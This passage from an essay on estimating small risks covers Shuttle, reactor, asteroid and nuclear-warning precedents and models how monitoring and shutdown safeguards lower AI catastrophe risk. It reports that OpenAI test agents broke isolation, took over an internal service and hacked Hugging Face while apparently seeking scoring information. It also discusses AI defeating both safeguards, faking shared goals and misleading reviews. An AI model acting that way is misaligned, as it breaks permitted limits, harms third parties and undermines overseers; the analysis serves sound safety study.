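Littlewood and Strigini report that in data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running, or about 0.02 percent a year. A program with hundreds of such faults would fail every few decades or more often, yet testers would be unlikely to find any particular one.

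### The Space Shuttle

NASA's Space Shuttle programme provided a clear test of a very small engineering estimate. In January 1986 the Shuttle *Challenger* broke up on the programme's 25th flight, killing its crew. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

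NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times before retiring it in 2011 and lost two orbiters, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, or about one every 68 flights. The table compares that record with estimates from the managers, the engineers and two formal studies. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives the results of both studies. The last column is a calculation that assumes the same risk on every flight.

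| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Chance of at least two losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| Wiggins study, lowest figure | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Wiggins study, highest figure | 1 in 1,000 | 0.8 percent |
| Working engineers | 1 in 100 | 39 percent |
| Weatherwax study | 1 in 35 | 90 percent |

The managers had no long record or detailed calculation behind their number. NASA officials argued that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or ought to be. Yet 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought careful selection and inspection might bring the failure rate for a solid-fuel rocket below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

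NASA officials also treated damage on earlier shuttle flights as evidence of a safety margin. Hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the booster rockets, in one case through a third of the radius. Because a ring in a test had failed only when cut through a whole radius, the officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected any erosion. Nobody understood why it varied from flight to flight, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one.

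Better methods would have reduced the error but not eliminated it. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a detailed risk analysis before the shuttle's 25th flight would still have understated the danger by a factor of about five, because it would have missed or underestimated the problems that later destroyed *Challenger* and *Columbia*. In a retrospective analysis, NASA put the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12. If every flight had carried that risk, the chance of 24 successes before *Challenger* would have been only 12 percent, so either NASA was lucky or the retrospective figure is too high.

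Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk barely improved over those first 25 flights because NASA had not addressed its main causes. The risk fell substantially only after accidents had revealed those causes. Benjamin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the launch records of several rockets, where the chance of failure typically halved after about 40 flights as engineers removed each cause that a failure exposed. People cannot learn about extinction risk this way, because nobody would survive to study the failure.

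### The 1975 reactor study

Estimates for nuclear reactors fared better, although the first official figures were little more than opinion. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts in 1957 and, from their answers, put the chance of the worst kind of reactor accident at around one in a million per reactor per year. The commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact probability.

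In the 1970s a team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen spent three years estimating the risk of reactor accidents with fault trees instead of opinion. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which reported the results, notes that comparable commercial reactors had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melting. By the rule of three, that record alone could only show that the yearly risk per reactor was below about 1.5 percent. The study estimated the risk of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. That is 300 times lower than the record could support, and the difference had to come from the fault trees.

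An outside review led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and criticised the summary for hiding how uncertain the probabilities were. The regulator disowned the summary. According to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history of the episode, the study's reputation recovered when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979. The study had identified small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as important sources of risk, and both contributed to that accident.

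Benjamin and colleagues count three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is 1 per 5,000 reactor-years, or 0.02 percent a year for each reactor, which is four times the study's estimate. If the estimate had been right for every reactor, the chance of three or more such accidents in that many reactor-years would have been about 4 percent.

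The comparison is not entirely fair, because the study covered American water-cooled reactors and Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor of a different design. Excluding Chernobyl leaves two accidents. If the study's estimate were right, the chance of at least two would be about 17 percent, so they are not strong evidence against it. But three reactors melted down at Fukushima, and counting each of them separately would raise the observed rate to 1 in 3,000.

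Benjamin and colleagues think the study was roughly right about the failures it modelled. Counting only Fukushima, the one accident they class as a known risk, gives 1 in 15,000, close to the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000. They think risk analyses at the time did not cover the control-room instruments at Three Mile Island or the operators' actions at Chernobyl. These were missing branches in the scenario tree, and leaving them out made the study's total about four times too low.

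At least one analysis, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, concluded instead that the study's results were most likely too high by a factor of 12. Applied to core melts, that would mean a probability of 1 in 240,000 per reactor per year. At that rate, the record of core melts since then would have had only about a 1 in 500 chance, even without Chernobyl. The same analysis also judged the study's margins of error too narrow by a factor of 13, which was closer to the critics' view.

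A fourfold error is small compared with the error in the managers' estimate for the Shuttle, which was about 1,500 times too low. But measuring a rate near 0.02 percent a year took 15,000 reactor-years and three accidents, and the result still changes noticeably depending on whether one Soviet reactor is included.

### Small probabilities with good support

We can be confident in some very small probabilities. In a lottery that draws six numbers from 49, a ticket has a 1 in 13,983,816 chance of winning the jackpot. The draw might be faulty or rigged, but that would raise the ticket's chance only if it favoured that ticket's numbers. Ord and colleagues accept that running a lottery requires being able to calculate probabilities below one in a million.

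The lottery figure is trustworthy because we know that each combination is equally likely, and anyone can count the combinations. The low estimate for natural extinction is based on the 200,000 years that humans have survived, and the one for colliders is based on a physical bound set by the cosmic-ray collisions that the Moon and stars have survived. Similarly, the NRC study states that a power reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb because only 3 to 5 percent of its fuel is the kind of uranium that weapons need. That claim depends on the composition of the fuel, so it is much more secure than the core-melt estimates based on fault trees.

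Combining different kinds of argument is especially useful because a second argument can still hold if the first fails, but the arguments must be independent. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs failed together more often than they would have by chance, partly because some inputs were difficult for every team. Experts who rely on the same theory may likewise make the same mistake.

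An error can also mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that when an argument gives an extremely low probability, almost any other value will be higher. This is convincing for one in a billion but less so for 0.02 percent a year, because many plausible values are lower than that. Even so, correcting an error can lower the estimate by at most 0.02 percentage points, while it could raise it by a full point or more. Allowing for error therefore raises the expected risk unless the lower values are much more likely.

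Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel. They also apply their formula to their own argument. If there is a 90 percent chance that readers should take a report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, and a 10 percent chance that one in a million is right, the overall probability is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

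### How 0.02 percent for AI compares

A risk of 0.02 percent a year from AI has none of these supports. Chatbots based on large language models have been in wide use for only about four years, and an observer who relied only on the absence of a catastrophe so far should give even odds on another four years without one. Developers also keep replacing the systems. Littlewood and Strigini consider how much confidence a method's past successes justify in its next product. If we start from ignorance, *n* successes in *n* attempts give a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next attempt succeeds. Ten safe releases would therefore leave a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh is unsafe. Almost nobody believes the risk of catastrophe from a new model is that high, but the reasons for a lower estimate have to come from something other than the ten releases.

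The record also contains warnings, such as the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked into another company. Nobody died, but the small amount of damage is weak evidence that the next failure will also be small if the developers did not expect the behaviour and cannot explain its limits. Feynman made the same objection about the eroded seals.

There is also no known mechanism from which to calculate the risk. The odds of a lottery can be calculated because it has a fixed list of outcomes, but nobody can list everything that advanced AI systems might do. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even conventional software fails because of combinations of events that are hard to foresee, and that it lacks the smooth response to stress that lets engineers build a bridge with strength to spare.

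There is also no natural evidence that sets an upper limit on the risk. Such evidence existed for particle colliders, because cosmic rays had long caused similar collisions without disaster. The closest substitute here is the difficulty of killing people in remote places, but that does not limit the chance of a permanent loss of human control.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how public bodies should assess such risks, argues that AI differs from the *Challenger* case only in degree, because NASA's engineers had no large trials to draw on either. But the difference is considerable, because Feynman could start from nearly 2,900 rocket flights and the engineers had seen the damaged seals.

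The engineering record suggests how large the omissions in an AI estimate could be. Benjamin and colleagues found that unknown or underrated risks were commonly four or five times as large as the known ones. They recommend a margin of about four for new technology developed under time pressure without safety as the top priority, and up to nine in extreme cases. If a scenario tree for AI gave 0.02 percent a year, those margins would raise it to 0.1 or 0.2 percent. Most of their data come from spaceflight, so this is only an illustration. They also found that the American Delta rocket had almost no hidden risk on its first flight, because its designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an older model. Nobody has had a comparable chance to correct the causes of an AI catastrophe.

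These weaknesses make it hard to dismiss the higher estimates, and giving those even a small probability can greatly raise the overall estimate. Someone who gives a 2 percent chance to the view that AI poses a risk of 1 percent a year arrives at a total of 0.02 percent a year, even if every other view they consider puts the risk at zero. The weaknesses do not show that 0.02 percent is too low, however, because the sceptics' 0.0015 percent has no better support and could still be right.

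## How safeguards enter the calculation

Adding a safeguard to an AI system can change an estimate of 0.02 percent a year by making a catastrophe less likely. The safeguard may also produce evidence about how likely a catastrophe was before it was added, and that evidence can raise the estimate even when the safeguard has reduced the risk.

### Lower risk and better evidence

New earthquake research has raised the estimated risk from some nuclear reactors, although neither the strength of the reactors nor the frequency of earthquakes had changed. For *Implications of Updated Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Estimates* (2010), staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission re-examined 96 plants in the central and eastern United States using newer data and models of earthquakes there. At a number of plants, the estimated chance that an earthquake damages the reactor core rose by between 1 in 100,000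 and 1 in 10,000 a year. If an operator then strengthened one of these plants enough to remove half of the newly discovered risk, the plant would be safer than before the research, but its estimated risk would still be higher than the old estimate.

Evidence can also lower an estimate. Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Only 5.2 percent of those with access to language models from mid-2025 completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed superforecasters and experts before and after the results came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecaster had expected 27 percent to complete the tasks with language models and 12 percent without.

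The forecasters' median estimate of the chance that people cause a major disease outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent after they saw the results, although the trial had not made any laboratory safer. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

Nobody can be sure beforehand that a test will raise their estimate, because anyone who was sure should already have raised it. For example, a developer might see a 10 percent chance that a system poses a risk of 0.11 percent a year and a 90 percent chance that it poses a risk of 0.01 percent, which averages to 0.02 percent. A test that shows which figure is right will move the estimate to 0.11 or 0.01 percent, but before the test the expected result is 0.02 percent.

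The test reduces the risk only if somebody acts on a bad result. If the developer would respond by reducing the risk from 0.11 to 0.03 percent, the test lowers the expected risk from 0.02 to 0.012 percent. But when a bad result comes, the developer's estimate rises from 0.02 percent before the test to 0.03 percent after the repair, even though the repair cut the risk by almost three quarters. Anyone who saw only those two numbers would think the system had become more dangerous, so a developer judged on the number alone would do better not to test.

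### A model with two safeguards

A simple model shows how far safeguards might lower the risk itself. Its inputs are illustrative, with starting values that give 0.02 percent.

yearly risk = *f* × *c* × [*m* + (1 − *m*)*s*]

Here *f* is the number of dangerous incidents a year, meaning events that could grow into a catastrophe if nothing stopped them, and *c* is the chance that an unstopped incident becomes an existential catastrophe. Monitoring misses an incident with probability *m*. When monitoring catches one, the attempt to shut the system down fails with probability *s*. The expression in brackets is the share of incidents that go unstopped.

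Let *f* be 0.04, or one dangerous incident every 25 years, and let *c* be 0.01, *m* 0.2 and *s* 0.375. Out of 1,000 incidents, monitoring would miss 200 and catch 800. Shutdown would fail in 300 of the 800, so 500 incidents would go unstopped and 5 would become existential catastrophes. A thousand incidents would take 25,000 years, which makes one catastrophe per 5,000 years, or 0.02 percent a year. (This ignores the fact that the first catastrophe could end the series.)

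The table shows what happens if better monitoring halves *m*, rehearsing shutdowns cuts *s* to 0.125, and incident reporting helps developers remove enough causes to halve *f*. How realistic these improvements are depends on the evidence for each measure.

| Change | Incidents that go unstopped | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 percent | 0.02 percent |
| Better monitoring | 43.75 percent | 0.0175 percent |
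| Better shutdown | 30 percent | 0.012 percent |
| Better monitoring and shutdown | 21.25 percent | 0.0085 percent |
| Both, and half as many incidents | 21.25 percent | 0.00425 percent |

Halving the number of missed incidents lowers the risk by only an eighth, because detecting an incident doesn't help if the shutdown then fails. Even perfect monitoring would leave a risk of 0.015 percent a year. Once shutdown is more reliable, the same improvement in monitoring lowers the risk by 29 percent. Halving the total number of incidents halves the risk, however reliable monitoring and shutdown are.

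Together the three measures divide the risk by 4.7, whatever the starting values of *f* and *c*, but the remaining risk depends heavily on those values. If one unstopped incident in ten became an existential catastrophe, instead of one in a hundred, the risk would start at 0.2 percent a year and all three measures would reduce it to 0.0425 percent, still more than twice 0.02 percent. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration on AI gave estimates that differed by a factor of nearly 200, so disagreement about the starting point is larger than the combined effect of the safeguards in this model.

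The model may also overstate how much safeguards reduce the risk, because it uses their average success rate. The incidents most likely to end in catastrophe are probably the hardest to notice and stop. Suppose that only one incident in ten could become existential, and that safeguards stop only a tenth of those incidents. If a tenth of those not stopped became existential, the yearly risk would be 0.036 percent, even with safeguards still stopping half of all incidents.

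### When one cause defeats both safeguards

An AI system that gained control of the computers behind both the monitoring and the shutdown command would defeat both safeguards at once. This is a common-cause failure, and testing each safeguard on its own could easily fail to reveal it. If such a cause defeated both safeguards in 10 percent of incidents, in addition to their separate failures, the share of incidents that go unstopped with all three improvements in place would rise from 21 to 29 percent. The yearly risk would rise from 0.00425 to 0.0058 percent.

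About a third of that 0.0058 percent comes from the common cause, and improving the separate failure rates further could not remove it. The reduction from the original 0.02 percent is therefore 3.4-fold instead of 4.7-fold. If the common cause was present from the start, the original figure should have been 0.022 percent, which makes the reduction 3.8-fold.

Common causes of failure do even more harm when safeguards are meant to back each other up. Monitoring and shutdown in the model cannot replace each other, because both have to work. A second monitor, by contrast, is useful because it can catch incidents the first one misses. If each monitor misses 20 percent of incidents, both miss only 4 percent when their failures are independent, but 20 percent when they miss the same incidents, in which case the second monitor adds nothing.

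*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example with ten safety techniques, any one of which is enough to prevent a failure. If each has a 10 percent chance of failing and the failures are independent, all ten fail together in one case out of ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10 percent. A common cause that defeated all ten in 1 percent of cases would raise the chance of all ten failing from the independent figure to about 1 percent, an increase of a hundred million times.

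Aircraft designers have made this mistake. The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems, each with its own pumps and fluid, and the aviation industry considered it impossible for all three to fail. In 1989, fragments from a burst engine disabled all three on one flight.

Dung and Mai also compared seven real or proposed techniques for making AI systems safe through training or design, and asked which of seven conditions might make each one fail. The three techniques that fit most easily into current training methods shared nearly all their weaknesses. For example, a system that learned early in training to pretend to share human goals might get past all three. The techniques with the fewest weaknesses included two that companies would find costly to adopt. Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory, and it leaves out monitoring, so it can't be used to set a percentage in the model.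 But it is a good reason not to assume that safeguards for AI fail independently.

### What experts expect safeguards to achieve

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about AI risks with and without safeguards (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each of the first two, the experts saw a summary of everyone's answers and could revise their own, a procedure called the Delphi method. They rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each risk.

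The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 AI risks each had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no additional measures against them. With "pragmatic mitigations", meaning practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, five stayed above 10 percent and all 24 stayed above 5 percent. The table gives the mean estimates for some of the highest risks.

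| Risk | No additional measures | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5 percent | 12 percent |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21 percent | 12 percent |
| Concentration of power | 18 percent | 11 percent |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6 percent | 7 percent |

Converted to constant yearly rates, these reductions are 1.7-fold to 2.5-fold, smaller than the combined reduction in the model. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations in one sentence, so the experts may have imagined very different policies. The researchers also did not ask the experts which measures would work, and they point out that high estimates had more room to fall.

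The percentages are so far above 0.02 percent a year partly because the survey set a low threshold for a catastrophe: a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The forecasting tournament's threshold for a global catastrophe was about 820 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that AI risk specialists may be less well calibrated than trained forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried.

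Adding up the 24 risks would also be wrong. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warn against combining them into one figure because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon. If 18 risks of 10 percent each were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent, but the risks are not independent and the experts never estimated that chance.

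In a smaller study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert gave 0.3 percent, rising to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell back to 0.4 percent if AI companies also prevented users from getting around their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. This threefold reduction is close to the model's result with a common cause, but the match means little because the model's inputs are invented.

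People's answers to "what if" questions may not match what they believe once the condition is met. The median expert in the same study put the yearly risk at 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Yet the median forecaster in the later survey by Parry and colleagues initially put the risk at only 0.3 percent. That survey covered partly different specialists and used a slightly broader definition of an outbreak.

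### Safeguards that encourage risk-taking

People who feel better protected may take more risks, an effect called risk compensation. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States sent more guards to its nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that extra guards could make the facilities less secure. A larger force is more likely to include someone who secretly helps terrorists, each guard may leave work to the others, and an organisation that feels safer may become less careful.

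*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards and found support for only two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Matthew Bunn's reply, *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, argued that more guards can also make a traitor easier to handle, because there are enough people to ensure that nobody is alone at a critical post. Extra protection therefore need not backfire, and a debate about guards cannot show how strongly AI developers would react to better safeguards.

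The model shows how much extra risk-taking would cancel the benefit of better safeguards. A company with better monitoring, for example, might feel able to release a more capable system sooner. If halving the share of missed incidents led developers to take risks that caused 14 percent more dangerous incidents, the yearly risk would return to 0.02 percent. If both monitoring and shutdown improved, incidents would have to rise to about 2.4 times their original number to cancel the benefit.

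## What monitoring would change

A monitor helps to stop a dangerous incident only if it covers the activity in which the incident happens, recognises the danger, and raises the alarm early enough for somebody to act. The miss rate is therefore

*m* = 1 − (coverage × recognition × timeliness)

Coverage is the share of dangerous incidents that happen in activity the monitor checks. Recognition is the share of those incidents that set off an alarm, and timeliness is the share of those alarms that leave enough time to act.

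Suppose a monitor covers 90 percent of dangerous incidents, recognises 90 percent of those it covers, and gives timely warning of 80 percent of those it recognises. Out of 1,000 incidents, it covers 900, recognises 810 and gives timely warning of 648, so it misses 352, or 35 percent. Even with perfect recognition, it would miss 28 percent. The model with two safeguards starts with a miss rate of 20 percent. To match that, each of the three values would have to be about 93 percent.

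If that model's other inputs stay the same, a miss rate of 35 percent gives a yearly risk of 0.024 percent instead of 0.02 percent. With no monitoring, the risk would be 0.04 percent.

The miss rate could be much higher for the most dangerous incidents, which may begin somewhere nobody thought to check, take an unfamiliar form and develop quickly. If coverage, recognition and timeliness for such incidents were 70, 50 and 50 percent, the monitor would miss 82.5 percent of them.

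### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one in a million runs of an AI system is dangerous, and a monitor flags 90 percent of dangerous runs and one in a thousand harmless ones. In ten million runs, the monitor will catch 9 of the 10 dangerous ones. It will also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,100 will be real.

If *p* is the share of runs that are dangerous, *d* the recognition rate and *a* the false-alarm rate, then

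P(danger given an alarm) = *pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*a*]

When *p* is very small, the result depends mostly on how *a* compares with *p*. The table changes only the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms in ten million runs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.09 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 8 percent |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 47 percent |

Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce false alarms but would usually lose some real ones too. A second monitor could instead check every alarm. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are unrelated, about 8 real alarms and 10 false ones will remain. If both monitors make the same mistakes, the second will remove none of the false alarms.

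A monitor that does well in a recognition test can still fail in use because of its false alarms. They use up the time that a real alarm is supposed to provide. At half an hour each, 10,000 false alarms would take 5,000 hours to investigate, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. Staff who have dismissed a thousand false alarms in a row will also probably look less carefully at the next alarm.

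### What silence proves

When a monitor raises no alarms, that is evidence of safety, and the evidence is stronger the more likely the monitor was to detect the danger. The developer in the earlier example sees a 10 percent chance that a system poses a risk of 0.11 percent a year and a 90 percent chance that it poses a risk of 0.01 percent. The developer runs the system under a monitor for a trial period and gets no alarm. The table shows what the developer should then believe, ignoring false alarms.

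| Chance that the monitor would detect the more dangerous system | Chance that the system is the more dangerous one, after no alarm | Estimated yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 percent | 0.020 percent |
| 10 percent | 9.1 percent | 0.019 percent |
| 65 percent | 3.7 percent | 0.014 percent |
| 90 percent | 1.1 percent | 0.011 percent |

If the detection rate is known to be 90 percent and each trial is an independent chance to detect the danger, a second trial without an alarm would lower the estimate to about 0.0101 percent. Further trials lower the estimate much less if the detection rate is uncertain. If there is a 50 percent chance that the monitor cannot detect this kind of danger at all, the estimate will never fall below 0.0153 percent, however many trials pass without an alarm, because such a monitor would never raise one. If that chance is 90 percent, the estimate will never fall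 below 0.019 percent.

Developers can measure a monitor's detection rate for known dangers by planting harmless imitations and counting how many it flags, but they can't do this for dangers that nobody has thought of.

Monitoring can lower a risk estimate without changing the hazard itself, and asteroid surveys are close to an ideal example. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, which are large enough to cause a global disaster. Astronomers have now found about 95 percent, and none of these is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an impact by an asteroid between one and ten kilometres across at 1 in 6,000 in an average century. Given the survey results, his estimate for the next hundred years is 20 times lower, at 1 in 120,000.

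The asteroid surveys could also have raised the risk estimate. In December 2004 astronomers briefly gave Apophis, a smaller asteroid about 340 metres across, a chance of about 1 in 37 of hitting the Earth in 2029. Further observations ruled out an impact that year.

The absence of asteroid warnings is strong evidence against an impact because astronomers can estimate how many asteroids they have missed. If 95 of every 100 large asteroids a telescope detects are already catalogued, the catalogue is probably about 95 percent complete, after a correction for orbits that are hard to observe. Asteroids also follow predictable paths, so a warning could come decades ahead. Nobody has a comparable way to estimate how many dangerous behaviours an AI monitor has missed.

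Asteroid surveys make almost no difference to a total risk of 0.02 percent a year. Ord's estimate of the chance of a large asteroid impact in an average century works out to about 1 in 600,000 a year. That is less than 1 percent of the total, even if every such impact were an existential catastrophe.

### When warnings add risk

A false alarm about a nuclear attack could start a war, whereas one about an asteroid wastes some telescope time. Early warning lets a country launch its missiles before incoming ones destroy them, so the country could mistakenly launch them in response to an attack that isn't happening.

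On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated attack got into the live warning system of the North American air defence command, and screens there showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of missiles, and concluded within minutes that the alarm was false.

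On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five missiles coming from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he could not be certain. He thought that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

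Petrov's judgement also makes sense as a base-rate calculation. Suppose the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000 and the system gives a false alarm once every 1,000 days. An alarm is then about a hundred times more likely to be false than real. But in a crisis so severe that the daily chance of an attack is 1 in 100, the same alarm would be about ten times more likely to be real than false. A false alarm is especially dangerous in a crisis because the officers would have good reason to believe it.

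False alarms can cancel the benefit of monitoring even if they rarely lead to disaster. In the model with two safeguards, better monitoring lowered the yearly risk from 0.02 to 0.0175 percent, a reduction of 1 in 40,000 a year. One serious false alarm every ten years would cancel that reduction if each had a 1 in 4,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe. However, warning systems can also prevent mistakes. In 1979, the officers could tell there was no attack because the satellites and radars had detected nothing.

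Responding to an alarm about an AI system is usually much less dangerous than responding to a nuclear alarm, because staff can stop a test and restart it later. A false alarm mainly results in lost work, so developers can act on many more of them than a nuclear command can. This advantage would disappear if developers connected the alarm to an irreversible response, such as an automatic counterattack on whoever seemed responsible.

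### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. The agents seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test was scored.

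The incident shows in unusual detail how long a developer can take to notice what its own systems are doing. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent exchanging messages with others, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test, but they decide not to stop it |
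| 5 July | After an outage and another alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after repairs |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose AI was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
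| 19 July | An alert about activity on OpenAI's own systems leads staff to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack on Hugging Face |

The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face early on 11 July. OpenAI's next alert came eight days and seven hours later and was about a different intrusion. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after that alert. By comparison, the agents had needed less than 13 hours to get from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to controlling parts of several clusters of machines.

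The victim, Hugging Face, noticed the intrusion sooner. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected it by using a language model to sort through security signals and then finding connections between them. It locked the agents out on 13 July, but they had already taken credentials and downloaded private code. The attack had run over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

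Part of the attack may have stopped by luck. According to METR, a large fraction of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, including all eleven that an AI review had identified as the most important coordinators. METR thinks an external process probably ended them but does not know why. OpenAI's list of events shows no alert that day.

Poor coverage explains some of the delay. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding work, and the attack came from research tests. But another monitor raised an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and staff traced it to the right kind of test. They saw that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and still let the test continue. After the second alert, the leaders responsible for the response did not realise how important those messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs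 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI says, more mildly, that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Earlier alarms would therefore not have been enough without a different rule for responding to them. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, it expects them to pause the activity. This makes pausing the default after a serious alarm, whereas on 27 June the staff needed a reason to stop the test. If everything went to plan, the whole response would take about an hour, well within the 13 hours that the agents needed.

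OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, partly because the dangerous behaviour was no longer rare. METR reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 50,000, the 700 attackers would be 1.4 percent of them. A monitor that detected 90 percent of the attackers and falsely flagged one in a thousand of the other agents would flag about 630 attackers and 49 others, so about 93 percent of its alarms would be real.

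Still, OpenAI made this claim after it knew what to look for, and the report gives no false-alarm rate. METR did not check the claim, because OpenAI's planned improvements were outside its investigation. A repeat of a known incident is also easier to detect than a new kind of incident. OpenAI is adding automated tests of whether its controls work, which could measure a detection rate, but only for the dangers it thinks to test. Developers report that monitoring a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable.

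Monitoring is also harder when there are many agents. METR's investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied heavily on AI systems to read them. These systems made errors, such as omitting a large amount of data, that the investigators did not catch for some time. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the analysis, was one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had given a misleading account. A monitor built on the same model as the system it checks may share that system's weaknesses, which makes a common-cause failure more likely.

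The incident would justify only a tentative change to the yearly risk. Suppose someone had no prior opinion about OpenAI's monitoring and counted the incident as one trial in which it failed. The rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to a run of successes would then put the chance of a miss next time at two thirds, which raises the risk in the two-safeguard model from 0.02 to about 0.032 percent a year. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because OpenAI has since changed its monitoring, and incidents that a developer stops early may never become public.

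## What shutdown rehearsal would change

A timely alarm is useful only if staff can then stop the system. A shutdown command can stay broken until an emergency because nobody tries to use it before then, whereas a broken web server gets repaired because its users notice within minutes.

On 25 February 1983, the protection system at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey sent the signal for an automatic shutdown, but the two circuit breakers that should have cut power to the control rods both stuck. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. Investigators then found that the automatic shutdown had also failed three days earlier. Nobody had noticed, because an operator had used the manual switch at almost the same moment.

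### Failure on demand

Engineers use the term failure on demand for the chance that a safeguard does not work at the moment somebody needs it. Suppose that hidden failures arise at random at a rate of λ per year, and that a test every τ years finds and repairs them. The chance that the safeguard is broken is zero just after a test and grows to about λτ just before the next one. The average is half of that:

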